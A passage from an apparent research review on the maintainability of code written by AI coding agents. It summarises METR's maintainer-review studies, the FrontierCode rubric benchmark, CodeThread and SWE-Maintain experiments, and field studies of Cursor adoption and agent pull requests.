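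*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* shows that comparing models before and after training is practical. It tested a basic model and a version that had first learned from examples, each before and after the same reinforcement learning, on 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified. After the reinforcement learning, the typical test that the models wrote to check their own work checked more things and was shorter, down from 42 lines to 39 for the basic model and 33 for the other. But the reward included a term for how well the models verified their work, so the improvement may be weak evidence of what a plain pass-or-fail reward would do. The comparison also didn't cover the structure of the models' repairs.

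## What maintainers reject in code that passes its tests

Maintainers review proposed changes to a project and can reject one even if it passes every test. In March 2026, the research organisation METR published a study in which maintainers rejected roughly half of agents' test-passing changes, adjusted for how often they reject human code. Hacky code was one reason, but some of the changes didn't solve the problem. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, turns maintainers' standards into a list of checks, which makes it easier to see what they object to. Both rely on maintainers' judgement, and code reviewers often disagree.

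### METR's first review

In August 2025, METR compared test results with a review by its own staff. It took 15 issues from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Both are large open-source projects, and their developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, passed all the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. The staff then picked one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None was mergeable as it stood.

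The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these faults. METR roughly estimated that a passing change needed another 26 minutes of work, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task.

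One of the passing changes added a function to stdlib-js that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store in several parts. The library already had a function for counting these characters. The agent didn't use it, and instead wrote a helper that finds the boundaries between characters and worked out the count from those. It also added three checks on the inputs that METR considered redundant, and this guard:

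```javascript
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
    return '';
}
```

A list can't have a negative length, so `count` is always at least 1 and the guard never takes effect. The helper is easier to justify because it also records where each character starts, which the function needs later. METR estimated that the whole change needed 15 minutes of repairs.

Many of the faults had little to do with hacky code. In another stdlib-js task, the reviewers found nothing wrong with how the agent wrote the function, but they rejected the change because its tests, documentation and formatting fell short. Better instructions might have prevented some of these faults, since the prompt didn't mention the project's documentation. But the prompt did include an instruction to run the project's linting checks, and three of the four passing changes still had formatting, linting or type errors.

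Four passing changes are too few to estimate how often such changes are mergeable. Even if half of all passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers also didn't maintain either project, and both projects have stricter standards than a lot of software needs.

### The March 2026 study

In METR's second, larger study, four real maintainers reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

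A maintainer reviewed each change and either accepted it or requested improvements, giving the main reason for not accepting it. METR didn't reveal whether a person or an agent had written the change, though a maintainer could sometimes have guessed from the style. The automatic checks that projects usually run on a pull request weren't available, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the agents.

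Since reviewers' opinions vary, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports agents' results as a share of that figure:

```text
adjusted score = share of agents' changes accepted
                 ---------------------------------
                 share of human changes accepted

example:         34% / 68% = 50%
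```

If an agent passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 17 of those changes, its adjusted score is 17%/0.68, or 25%, which is 25 percentage points below its test score. The test score is not adjusted because all the human changes pass the tests.

In the study, the adjusted score was 24.2 points below the test score on average. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Across the three projects, the gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it is hard to tell whether the project or that reviewer has stricter standards.

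METR checked two possible sources of error. Maintainers saw several solutions to the same issue, which could have made them harsher or more lenient over time, but the order of the reviews had no detectable effect. METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests. In a check of 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, valid code had failed the tests for only one issue.

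The adjustment is rough because the 68% is based on only 47 human changes, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. An agent with an acceptance rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good code but never accept bad code. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 changes are good. If maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, they accept about 33, and the adjusted score is 49% instead of 40%. The adjusted score could also be too low. The human changes were already part of the projects, so maintainers may have recognised some of them and been more inclined to accept them, which would have raised the baseline.

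### Reasons for refusal

METR sorted most of the refusals into three groups:

- code quality: the change is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's conventions;
- breaking other code: the change damages something unrelated to the issue;
- core functionality: the change doesn't solve the issue, or has bugs.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its test-passing code didn't solve the issue. Opus 4 failed fewer tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the extra passing changes had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker in code quality than the Claude models.

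The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how much of the code is hacky. Part of the gap comes from bugs the tests missed, and more thorough tests could close that part without making any code easier to maintain. But the maintainers gave only one main reason for each rejection, so code rejected for a bug could have been messy as well.

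Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the gap shows a fixed limit on agents' ability. METR thinks better prompts and harnesses could probably solve many of the quality problems. It found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores. The newest model it tested came out in September 2025.

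The study is also weak evidence about non-standard tasks, because SWE-bench Verified requires so little design. The human changes averaged only about 17 lines.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote down their standards in advance, so the benchmark can grade any number of changes with the same rubric, whereas METR's maintainers had to read every change.

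Each criterion in a rubric is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would make the maintainer refuse the change, such as a bug or an edit to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover preferences, such as clearer names. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets:

| Criterion (constructed example) | Type | Weight | Change A | Change B |
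|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters contain the right amounts | blocker | 50 | met | met |
| New code uses the existing date reader | blocker | 20 | met | not met |
| Names are clear | non-blocker | 20 | not met | met |
| No repeated code | non-blocker | 10 | met | met |
| **Score** | | | **80** | **0** |

Under this rule, a tidy but broken program can't beat a working one, as it could under a plain weighted total. The score also depends heavily on the choice of blockers. If the maintainer had made the date reader a non-blocker, change B would also have scored 80.

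FrontierCode uses several methods to check the criteria:

- Hidden tests check behaviour, and ordinary commands check that the project still builds and meets its style rules.
- If the agent has chosen different names or wording from the reference solution, a model can adapt the tests to fit. This addresses the problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned.
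- Scope checks limit which files the agent may edit and how many lines it may change. A model can also check that an edit stays within a particular function.
- The benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. If they pass, they can't detect the problem that the agent was supposed to fix.
- A model reads the change and grades qualities such as readability against written instructions.

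A scope check can catch an agent that rewrites half a project to fix one line. But a check with too tight a limit could also penalise an agent for reorganising code that needs it. The maintainer sets the limit for each task, so they have to anticipate how much reorganisation a good solution might involve.

Running the agent's tests on the old code has a weakness too. If the task is to add a function, a test that calls the function without checking the result will still fail on the old code, because the function doesn't exist there. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark, can catch this by running the agent's tests on working code and again after replacing the relevant code with a version that does nothing. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second. A test that never checks the result would pass both times.

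Grading by a model is probably the least reliable method. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared model judges' verdicts with test results on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges could be very accurate on changes that worked and still accept many that didn't. They were also more likely to accept a failed change if it came from an agent that solved more issues overall. FrontierCode reduces this risk by using tests to check correctness where possible and using the model mainly to judge style and design. The model could still make similar mistakes about design, and tests wouldn't expose them.

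Lu and colleagues also had the developers test their own rubrics. Each developer tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then tried to write a good solution that the rubric would wrongly reject. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the rubric could tell them apart.

### The LOG_WARNING example

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, and then use it for every warning in the project.

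Some warnings are several lines long. The rubric requires the whole message to go through the new function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it only for the first line. With the messages reworded and shortened, the two versions look like this:

```cpp
// what the rubric requires
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may depend on them.\n";

// what Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
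LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Other files may depend on them.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` writes to standard error. `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes there too, so the program prints the same text with either one, and a test of that output gives the same result for both.

Suppose the owners later want to keep warnings in a log file. They only need to change the function:

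```cpp
// constructed example

// today
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & { return std::cerr << "warning: "; }

// after the change
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & { return log_file << "warning: "; }
```

The version the rubric requires now sends the whole warning to the file, but Opus 4.8's version sends only the first line there. The second line still appears on the user's screen, without the prefix or the line that explains it. A developer would have to search the project for every leftover use of `std::cerr` and work out which ones belong to a warning. The task was meant to put warning handling in one place, and the agent's version only partly does that.

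The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so a change that got everything else right would still score zero. That seems strict for a fault that takes a few minutes to fix and causes trouble only if the function changes. Another maintainer might have accepted the change with a comment, or missed the problem.

Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, although the top model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition keeps the tasks private so they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from examining the rubrics or checking its claim that FrontierCode wrongly accepts far fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, a rival benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check.

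### How far to trust maintainers' judgement

METR's maintainers refused about a third of the human changes, even though their own projects had accepted them. Most of these refusals seem to have been over final details. When the maintainers rated how close each change was to being mergeable, the human changes averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%.

Disagreement over final details does not explain most of the gap between agents' test scores and their acceptance rates. When METR applied a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

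Maintainers may also have been right to reject some of the human code. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an October update with more demanding criteria, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's reviews often found unusual inputs that the original code handled badly, and in one case a security vulnerability. A project's decision to merge code is therefore weak evidence that the code is good. METR's adjusted score is better understood as a comparison with accepted human code than as the share of agents' changes that are free of faults.

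People tend to agree more when the question is narrow. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow projects' written rules, two raters judged whether 150 automatic checks matched the rules they were meant to enforce. They agreed on 94% of them. Researchers often report such results as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance, here about 78.6% of the time, so kappa is lower than the raw figure:

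```text
kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.94 − 0.786) / (1 − 0.786)
      = 0.72
```

Broader judgements can be much less consistent. In *VeeReview* (2026), raters classified pull requests by how well the verification matched the work, and their agreement was only 0.154, measured by kappa. *Toward Reusable Science with Readable Code and Reproducibility* (2021) asked people to rate the readability of pieces of code. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.196, where 1 means they ranked the pieces in the same order.

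This is a reason to split a decision into specific criteria, as FrontierCode does. Two maintainers who disagree about whether a change is good enough may still agree on whether it uses `LOG_WARNING()` for the whole message. But they may still disagree about whether that should matter, and graders using a detailed rubric can consistently enforce one maintainer's unusual preference.

Blinding is another strength of METR's study, because reviewers may judge code differently when they know an agent wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed all automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the agent's version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The survey always asked about human code first and worded the two questions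 slightly differently, which may explain part of the difference.

Ordinary merge records are harder to interpret than METR's study or FrontierCode because maintainers' decisions often depend on more than the code. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers closed some pull requests because they opposed AI-written code on principle or because the code looked AI-generated, and they closed most without comment. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which most rejected agent pull requests were duplicates, had failed builds or tests, or had reviewers who stopped responding. For human developers, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a study of 659,501 pull requests in which previous contact with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did.

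Code that maintainers accept may be no easier to maintain than code they reject. *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (2019) examined 28 Java projects and found that violations of a static analyser's rules predicted whether maintainers would accept a change no better than chance. The maintainers may have missed real problems, or the rules may have flagged things that experienced developers rightly ignore. Reviews can't settle which, because a maintainer reading a change can only estimate how hard it will be to modify later.

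## Whether agent-written code makes later changes harder

Coding agents complete somewhat fewer tasks when they build on agent-written code than when they build on human code. In two controlled experiments from 2026, the difference averaged between five and six percentage points. Much of it seems to come from code that behaves wrongly or unexpectedly, with little sign that messy structure caused it. But both experiments used small changes and short sequences of changes, and only agents made the later changes. Results are mixed in studies of real projects, where people do much of the work. Code complexity rose after projects adopted the AI code editor Cursor, but agents' pull requests didn't clearly need more follow-up work than people's.

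### The same task on human and agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, from June 2026, introduced CodeThread, a method that turns an ordinary benchmark task into a two-step experiment:

1. The researchers take a project as it was before a known fix and delete the contents of certain functions, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. An agent fills in the functions again from a written description.
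3. The same agent then tries to resolve the benchmark's original issue, once on its own version of the functions and once on the human developers' version.

The issue and the hidden tests are the same both times, so a difference in results can't be due to a harder task. Before the third step, the agent's version has to pass every test of existing behaviour, so it isn't obviously broken. It also has to fail the tests for the issue, since passing them would mean the agent had already solved the later task by accident.

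The researchers tested four models on tasks from four benchmarks. For the main comparison, they used the 406 tasks on which all four models had produced a valid first step. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when a model worked on agent code instead of human code:

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
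| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The most extreme figures in the last row mean little because the comparison included only 16 FeatBench tasks. Claude's gain is one task, and GPT-5's fall is two. GLM 4.7's fall of 13.1 points is more reliable because it comes from about 260 tasks, many of which require long changes across several files. Over all 406 tasks, the average fall across the four models was about 5.5 points, though GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks on either version.

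The average fall was 8.2 points for refactoring, 6.8 for tasks that combined a feature with refactoring, 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. This order makes sense if the quality of existing code matters more when the task is to reorganise it. However, there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on them when it worked on agent code.

Each model tried each task only once per version, and an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In the full results, a model succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. By chance alone, about half of those successes would be on the human version, but about 292 were. The overall difference is therefore probably real, even though many of the individual differences are due to chance.

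### Changes in error handling

The researchers then measured the inherited code's cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity (a similar count that gives extra weight to nested branches) and two kinds of length. None of these measurements predicted which version would win.

A better predictor was whether the agent's functions checked their inputs or handled errors differently from the human ones. A small example shows how this can matter:

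```python
# constructed example

# human version
def read_pledge(row):
    return float(row["pledge"])           # stops if the column is missing

# agent version
def read_pledge(row):
    return float(row.get("pledge", 0))    # treats a missing column as zero
```

Both versions pass a test that uses a normal spreadsheet. Suppose the next task is to warn the treasurer about spreadsheets with no pledge column. In the human-written version, a missing column causes an error that an agent can catch. The agent-written version raises no error and reports that nobody has pledged anything.

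One real case is a C function that moves data between servers. The human version returned zero to signal to the rest of the program that the move had failed. The agent's version looked for certain words in the error message and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. The agent left this behaviour in place during the next task, and the new test failed. In a TypeScript project, an agent had added a `disabled` property to a menu option. Clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box, so all nine tests for the next task failed.

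When the agent had changed input checks or error handling in this way, the odds that the human version would win a disagreement were 1.83 times as high. For example, a human version that would otherwise win 60% of disagreements would win about 73%. The human version was also more likely to win when the agent's second change was longer on the agent code than on the human code, but the extra length could be a symptom of difficulty as well as a cause.

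A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, labelled which functions had changed behaviour. Its labels seem reliable enough, since a person who checked 50 agreed with the relevant distinction in 48, and a different model produced a similar result. But all the measured properties together explain only a small part of why one version won.

DeepSeek-V4 Pro also examined 262 cases where the agent's functions differed meaningfully from the human ones and only the human version led to success. It traced 54 of these failures (20.6%) to the difference it had identified. Nearly three-quarters had some other cause, which the researchers didn't isolate. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since there were also about 162 cases where only the agent's version led to success. Changed behaviour may therefore explain more than 20.6% of the real gap between agent and human code.

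### Three tasks in a row

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026) follows agents over slightly longer sequences. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode is a series of three changes that the project's developers made, in their original order. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. It starts each change in a new session, so only the code carries over.

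The researchers first replayed the developers' changes and confirmed that the tests from earlier tasks still passed after each one, except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code must be the cause.

The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each run with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of results. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they built on their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so random variation is unlikely to explain the later drops.

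The gap is much wider under a stricter standard, which requires an agent to solve the new task and leave all tests from earlier tasks passing. The table divides the results by the state of the agent's own code when the task began:

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on own code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
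| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes them, and the new task isn't already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

In 68% of cases, the agent started from code that already failed an earlier test, and these cases account for all of the agents' disadvantage when working on their own code. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'.

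Part of the 21.9-point fall follows from the scoring rule, which requires the agent to repair the inherited failure without seeing the failing test or being asked to fix it. But the share of new tasks that agents solved also fell by 7.6 points in these cases, which the rule can't explain.

An example from a library that reads lists of code changes shows how an old fault can spoil a new task. The agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as text. The developer wrapped the text so that the program could read it like a file, while the agent split it into lines:

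```python
# simplified

# developer
return cls(StringIO(data))

# agent
return cls(data.splitlines())     # loses the line endings
```

The missing line endings made the hidden tests fail. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. When the agent started from its own code, it reused the line-splitting approach it found there and failed, but it used `StringIO` and succeeded when it started from the developer's code.

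In 28% of inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the feature was missing rather than faulty. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 26% involved missing names or functions that didn't accept the expected inputs, and some of these may have occurred because the tests were too closely tied to the developers' choices. The instructions, with a median length of 24 words, may also have left out details that the tests required. Even when the only inherited failures were wrong results, agents' success rate on new tasks was 4.4 percentage points lower.

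Inherited failures may be less common in ordinary work than in SWE-Maintain. Developers usually add a new feature's tests to the project, where an agent can run them during later tasks. In SWE-Maintain those tests stay hidden, so an agent can break an old feature without finding out.

### Clean and messy versions of the same program

Isolating the effect of code structure requires two versions of a program that do the same thing but differ in tidiness. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six such pairs. For three, an agent made a clean project messier by copying logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into larger ones. For the other three, an agent tidied a project that had become messy naturally. They confirmed with tests that the behaviour stayed the same.

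Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks in Claude Code, ten times on each version, for 660 runs. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones, so cleaner code didn't raise its pass rate.

The messy code did take slightly more work. On the clean versions, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens and wrote 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, which may mean it was more confident in its changes. The difference in tokens read was larger, at 10.7%, for tasks that spanned several modules.

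Cleaning up the code helped in some cases but not others. In commons-bcel, a Java library, two functions of several hundred lines each chose what to do for every type of instruction. The cleaned-up version split them into named helpers, and on one task the agent could search for the right helper and read 35% fewer tokens. In genie, a system for managing computing jobs, the clean-up added helpers around the central logic without changing it. The agent read 8% more tokens there, because it had more functions to look through and none of them made the central logic easier to change. Results for single tasks are rough, because across ten runs of the same task, the highest token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

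Trivedi and Schmitt work for Sonar and used its analyser to define clean code. They also chose the projects and wrote the tasks. This might have favoured clean code, which makes it more convincing that test results didn't improve. But the agent already passed 92% of the tests on messy code, so there was little room to improve. The study also didn't check whether the agent had broken the project's existing tests, which was the damage that mattered most in SWE-Maintain.

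Chapados and colleagues cite this study to explain why better code didn't produce more correct programs in their own experiments. They gave agents working on SlopCodeBench reports on overly complex functions. With reports on both complexity and test coverage, average erosion in GPT-6 Luna's programs fell from about 0.70 to 0.01. If complex functions were a major cause of later failures, the final programs should have passed more hidden tests, but they passed an estimated 2.8 percentage points fewer, with an interval from −6.3 to +0.8.

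The experiment is an imperfect test of structure, because an agent can lower erosion by splitting a long function without simplifying its logic. Chapados and colleagues also suspect that the programs were too small for the benefits to show, and they expect structure to matter more as agents work on programs with millions of lines. They add that many failures come from misread instructions or overlooked cases, which can occur even in very simple functions.

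### Messy structure or broken behaviour

These experiments are good evidence that broken behaviour makes later tasks harder for agents. They are weaker evidence that messy structure is harmless.

The SWE-Maintain result of +2.7 points, for example, uses the stricter standard, which also counts earlier tests. On the new task alone, the difference for the same cases is −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. That result is consistent with messy structure making later changes modestly harder.

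Comparing only code that passes its earlier tests can also hide some of the harm caused by poor structure. Suppose an agent's first change duplicates the code that reads dates, and its second change updates only one copy and breaks an earlier test. SWE-Maintain would class the third task as having an inherited test failure, even though the duplication caused that failure. This could affect the third task but not the second, because the agent has made only one change before the second task.

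CodeThread found a disadvantage even though its inherited code always passed the existing tests. The results may differ for several reasons. The existing tests may not have covered the changes in error handling. CodeThread also used older models, and its later tasks tend to involve the functions the agent rewrote, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain have no functional connection to the earlier ones.

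Memorization could also favour the human code in CodeThread, since models have seen some of the SWE-bench Verified fixes in training. A remembered fix should fit the original function better than a version an agent has rewritten. The developers' code in SWE-Maintain might have the same advantage, although SWE-Maintain reports that the developers' code didn't help agents when their own code passed all earlier tests.

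One case in SWE-Maintain does look like a problem of structure. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developer defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used:

```python
# simplified

# developer
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range                 # the old name now works everywhere

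# agent
for tt in range(2, to_test):       # only this line works
```

Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the project contained newer code that also used `xrange`. On the agent's version, 8 of the 10 tests failed because `xrange` wasn't defined. The comparison is a little unfair, since people had written the newer code to work with the developer's version. A programmer working on the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name right away.

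SWE-Maintain also examined whether properties such as size and complexity predicted when an agent's passing code would hinder the next task. None did, but there were only 36 such cases. When the agent's earlier change was less complex than the developers', the agent was more likely to succeed on tasks that it failed on the developers' code. This hints that simpler code helps, but it was one of 24 estimates, so it could easily be a coincidence.

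A larger limitation is that agents had few design decisions to make in either experiment. The median SWE-Maintain project has 1,744 lines, and the developers' median change was 17 lines. In CodeThread, the first step covered an average of 3.5 functions, and the description told the agent how to implement them step by step. Neither experiment resembles the charity's program, where an agent has to design the whole structure and then keep working within it for years. SlopCodeBench is closer, but it has no version in which people wrote the earlier code.

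A person may also have more trouble with messy code than an agent, which can read a 1,744-line program in a few seconds and search it for every copy of a function. Recruiting enough developers to do CodeThread's follow-on tasks would have been impractical, so the experiments don't show how much agent-written code slows people down.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Real projects can show effects that build up over months, but the causes are harder to identify. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the project's first Cursor configuration file and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

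The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects that didn't. Suppose warnings from a static analyser rise from 100 to 150 in the first group and from 100 to 120 in the second. The method treats 20 of the 50 extra warnings in the first group as a rise that would have happened anyway and attributes the other 30 to Cursor. This is only valid if both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor, which is more plausible because their trends were similar before adoption.

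| Measure | Estimated change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not statistically significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static analyser warnings | +30.3% |
| Duplicated lines as a share of the code | +7.0% (not statistically significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but that increase had disappeared after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained. The estimates account for the size of the code, since a larger program naturally has more of both, and complexity still rose in models that accounted for how quickly a project was growing.

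He et al. also used a statistical model to test whether messy code slowed projects down later. They found that projects added fewer lines in the months after warnings and complexity had risen. This is the most direct field evidence for the usual argument that technical debt slows later work, but there are other possible explanations. A team might use Cursor to build a large feature and then have less to do. It would then add fewer lines while the complex code remained, even if that code wasn't slowing anyone down. Fewer new lines can also be a good sign, for example when developers reuse existing functions.

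The researchers couldn't see how heavily each project used Cursor, or whether the comparison projects used other AI tools. Half the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, and the study ended in August 2025, so larger teams using current agents might get different results.

Companies that analyse code have reported similar trends. According to Kadam, GitClear found that the share of copied code was rising while the share of code that developers moved during refactoring was falling. Sonar found that a newer model passed more tests on Java assignments but made more severe mistakes. Kadam treats both as weaker evidence than academic research. The companies also sell tools for finding such problems, so they have an interest in the results.

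### How long faults in AI-written code last

Faults do more harm the longer they stay in the code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked faults from 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's name. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub projects and five assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Claude. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit to find the faults it introduced, then checked whether each fault was still in the latest version of the project.

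The study found 484,366 new faults, of which 89.3% were code smells, signs of poor style or structure that don't stop a program from working. The most common, with 41,374 cases, was an error handler that catches too many kinds of error. In one case, Claude Code wrote a handler that ignored every error when a program loaded a file, though somebody fixed it within hours. So the needless try-catch blocks described earlier are common in real projects, even if some of the handlers are justified.

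About 91% of the commits introduced no fault that the analysers could detect. Of the faults the researchers could track, 22.7% were still there:

| Time since the AI commit | Faults still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

Older faults were about as likely to remain as newer ones. One explanation is that developers remove most faults soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest. But each row covers different commits, made with different versions of the tools, so the table doesn't follow one group of faults over time. Some faults may also have disappeared because developers deleted or rewrote the code for reasons other than fixing them.

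The study has no comparable figures for human-written code, so it can't show whether faults in AI-written code last unusually long. The AI commits also removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 14% of the reported faults were false alarms, and the method was wrong about whether a fault had survived in about 15% of cases.

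### Follow-up work after a merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares agents with people across 37,623 pull requests to GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. It follows the merged pull requests for 90 days, counting later commits to the file each one changed most and looking for commit messages that suggest somebody reversed a change.

| Who made the pull request | Share with a later reversal |
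|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people. Codex may write safer changes, or its users may give it easier tasks, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the reversals may also have undone a different change to the same file.

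Code from each of the five agents needed no more later commits per changed line than code written by people. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people's, but they were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of 2.5 later commits for a typical Claude Code pull request and 2.8 for a human one, so most of Claude Code's apparent advantage comes from dividing by size.

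The number of later commits is also an ambiguous measure of maintainability. A file may receive few commits because its code is good, because nobody uses the feature, or because developers are avoiding it. Ninety days may be too short for structural problems to matter.

Developers might compensate for agents' mistakes by spending more time on checking and repairs. Awan (2026) compared the habits of 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they began working with agents, and used 228 developers in projects without agents as a comparison group. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and testing improved slightly. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the projects without agents. Developers did about the same amount of coding as before, so there was no sign that repairs had added a lot of work. However, the study did not measure how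 difficult each change was, so it could have missed developers spending longer on the same amount of work.

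## What prompts, feedback and sampling can fix

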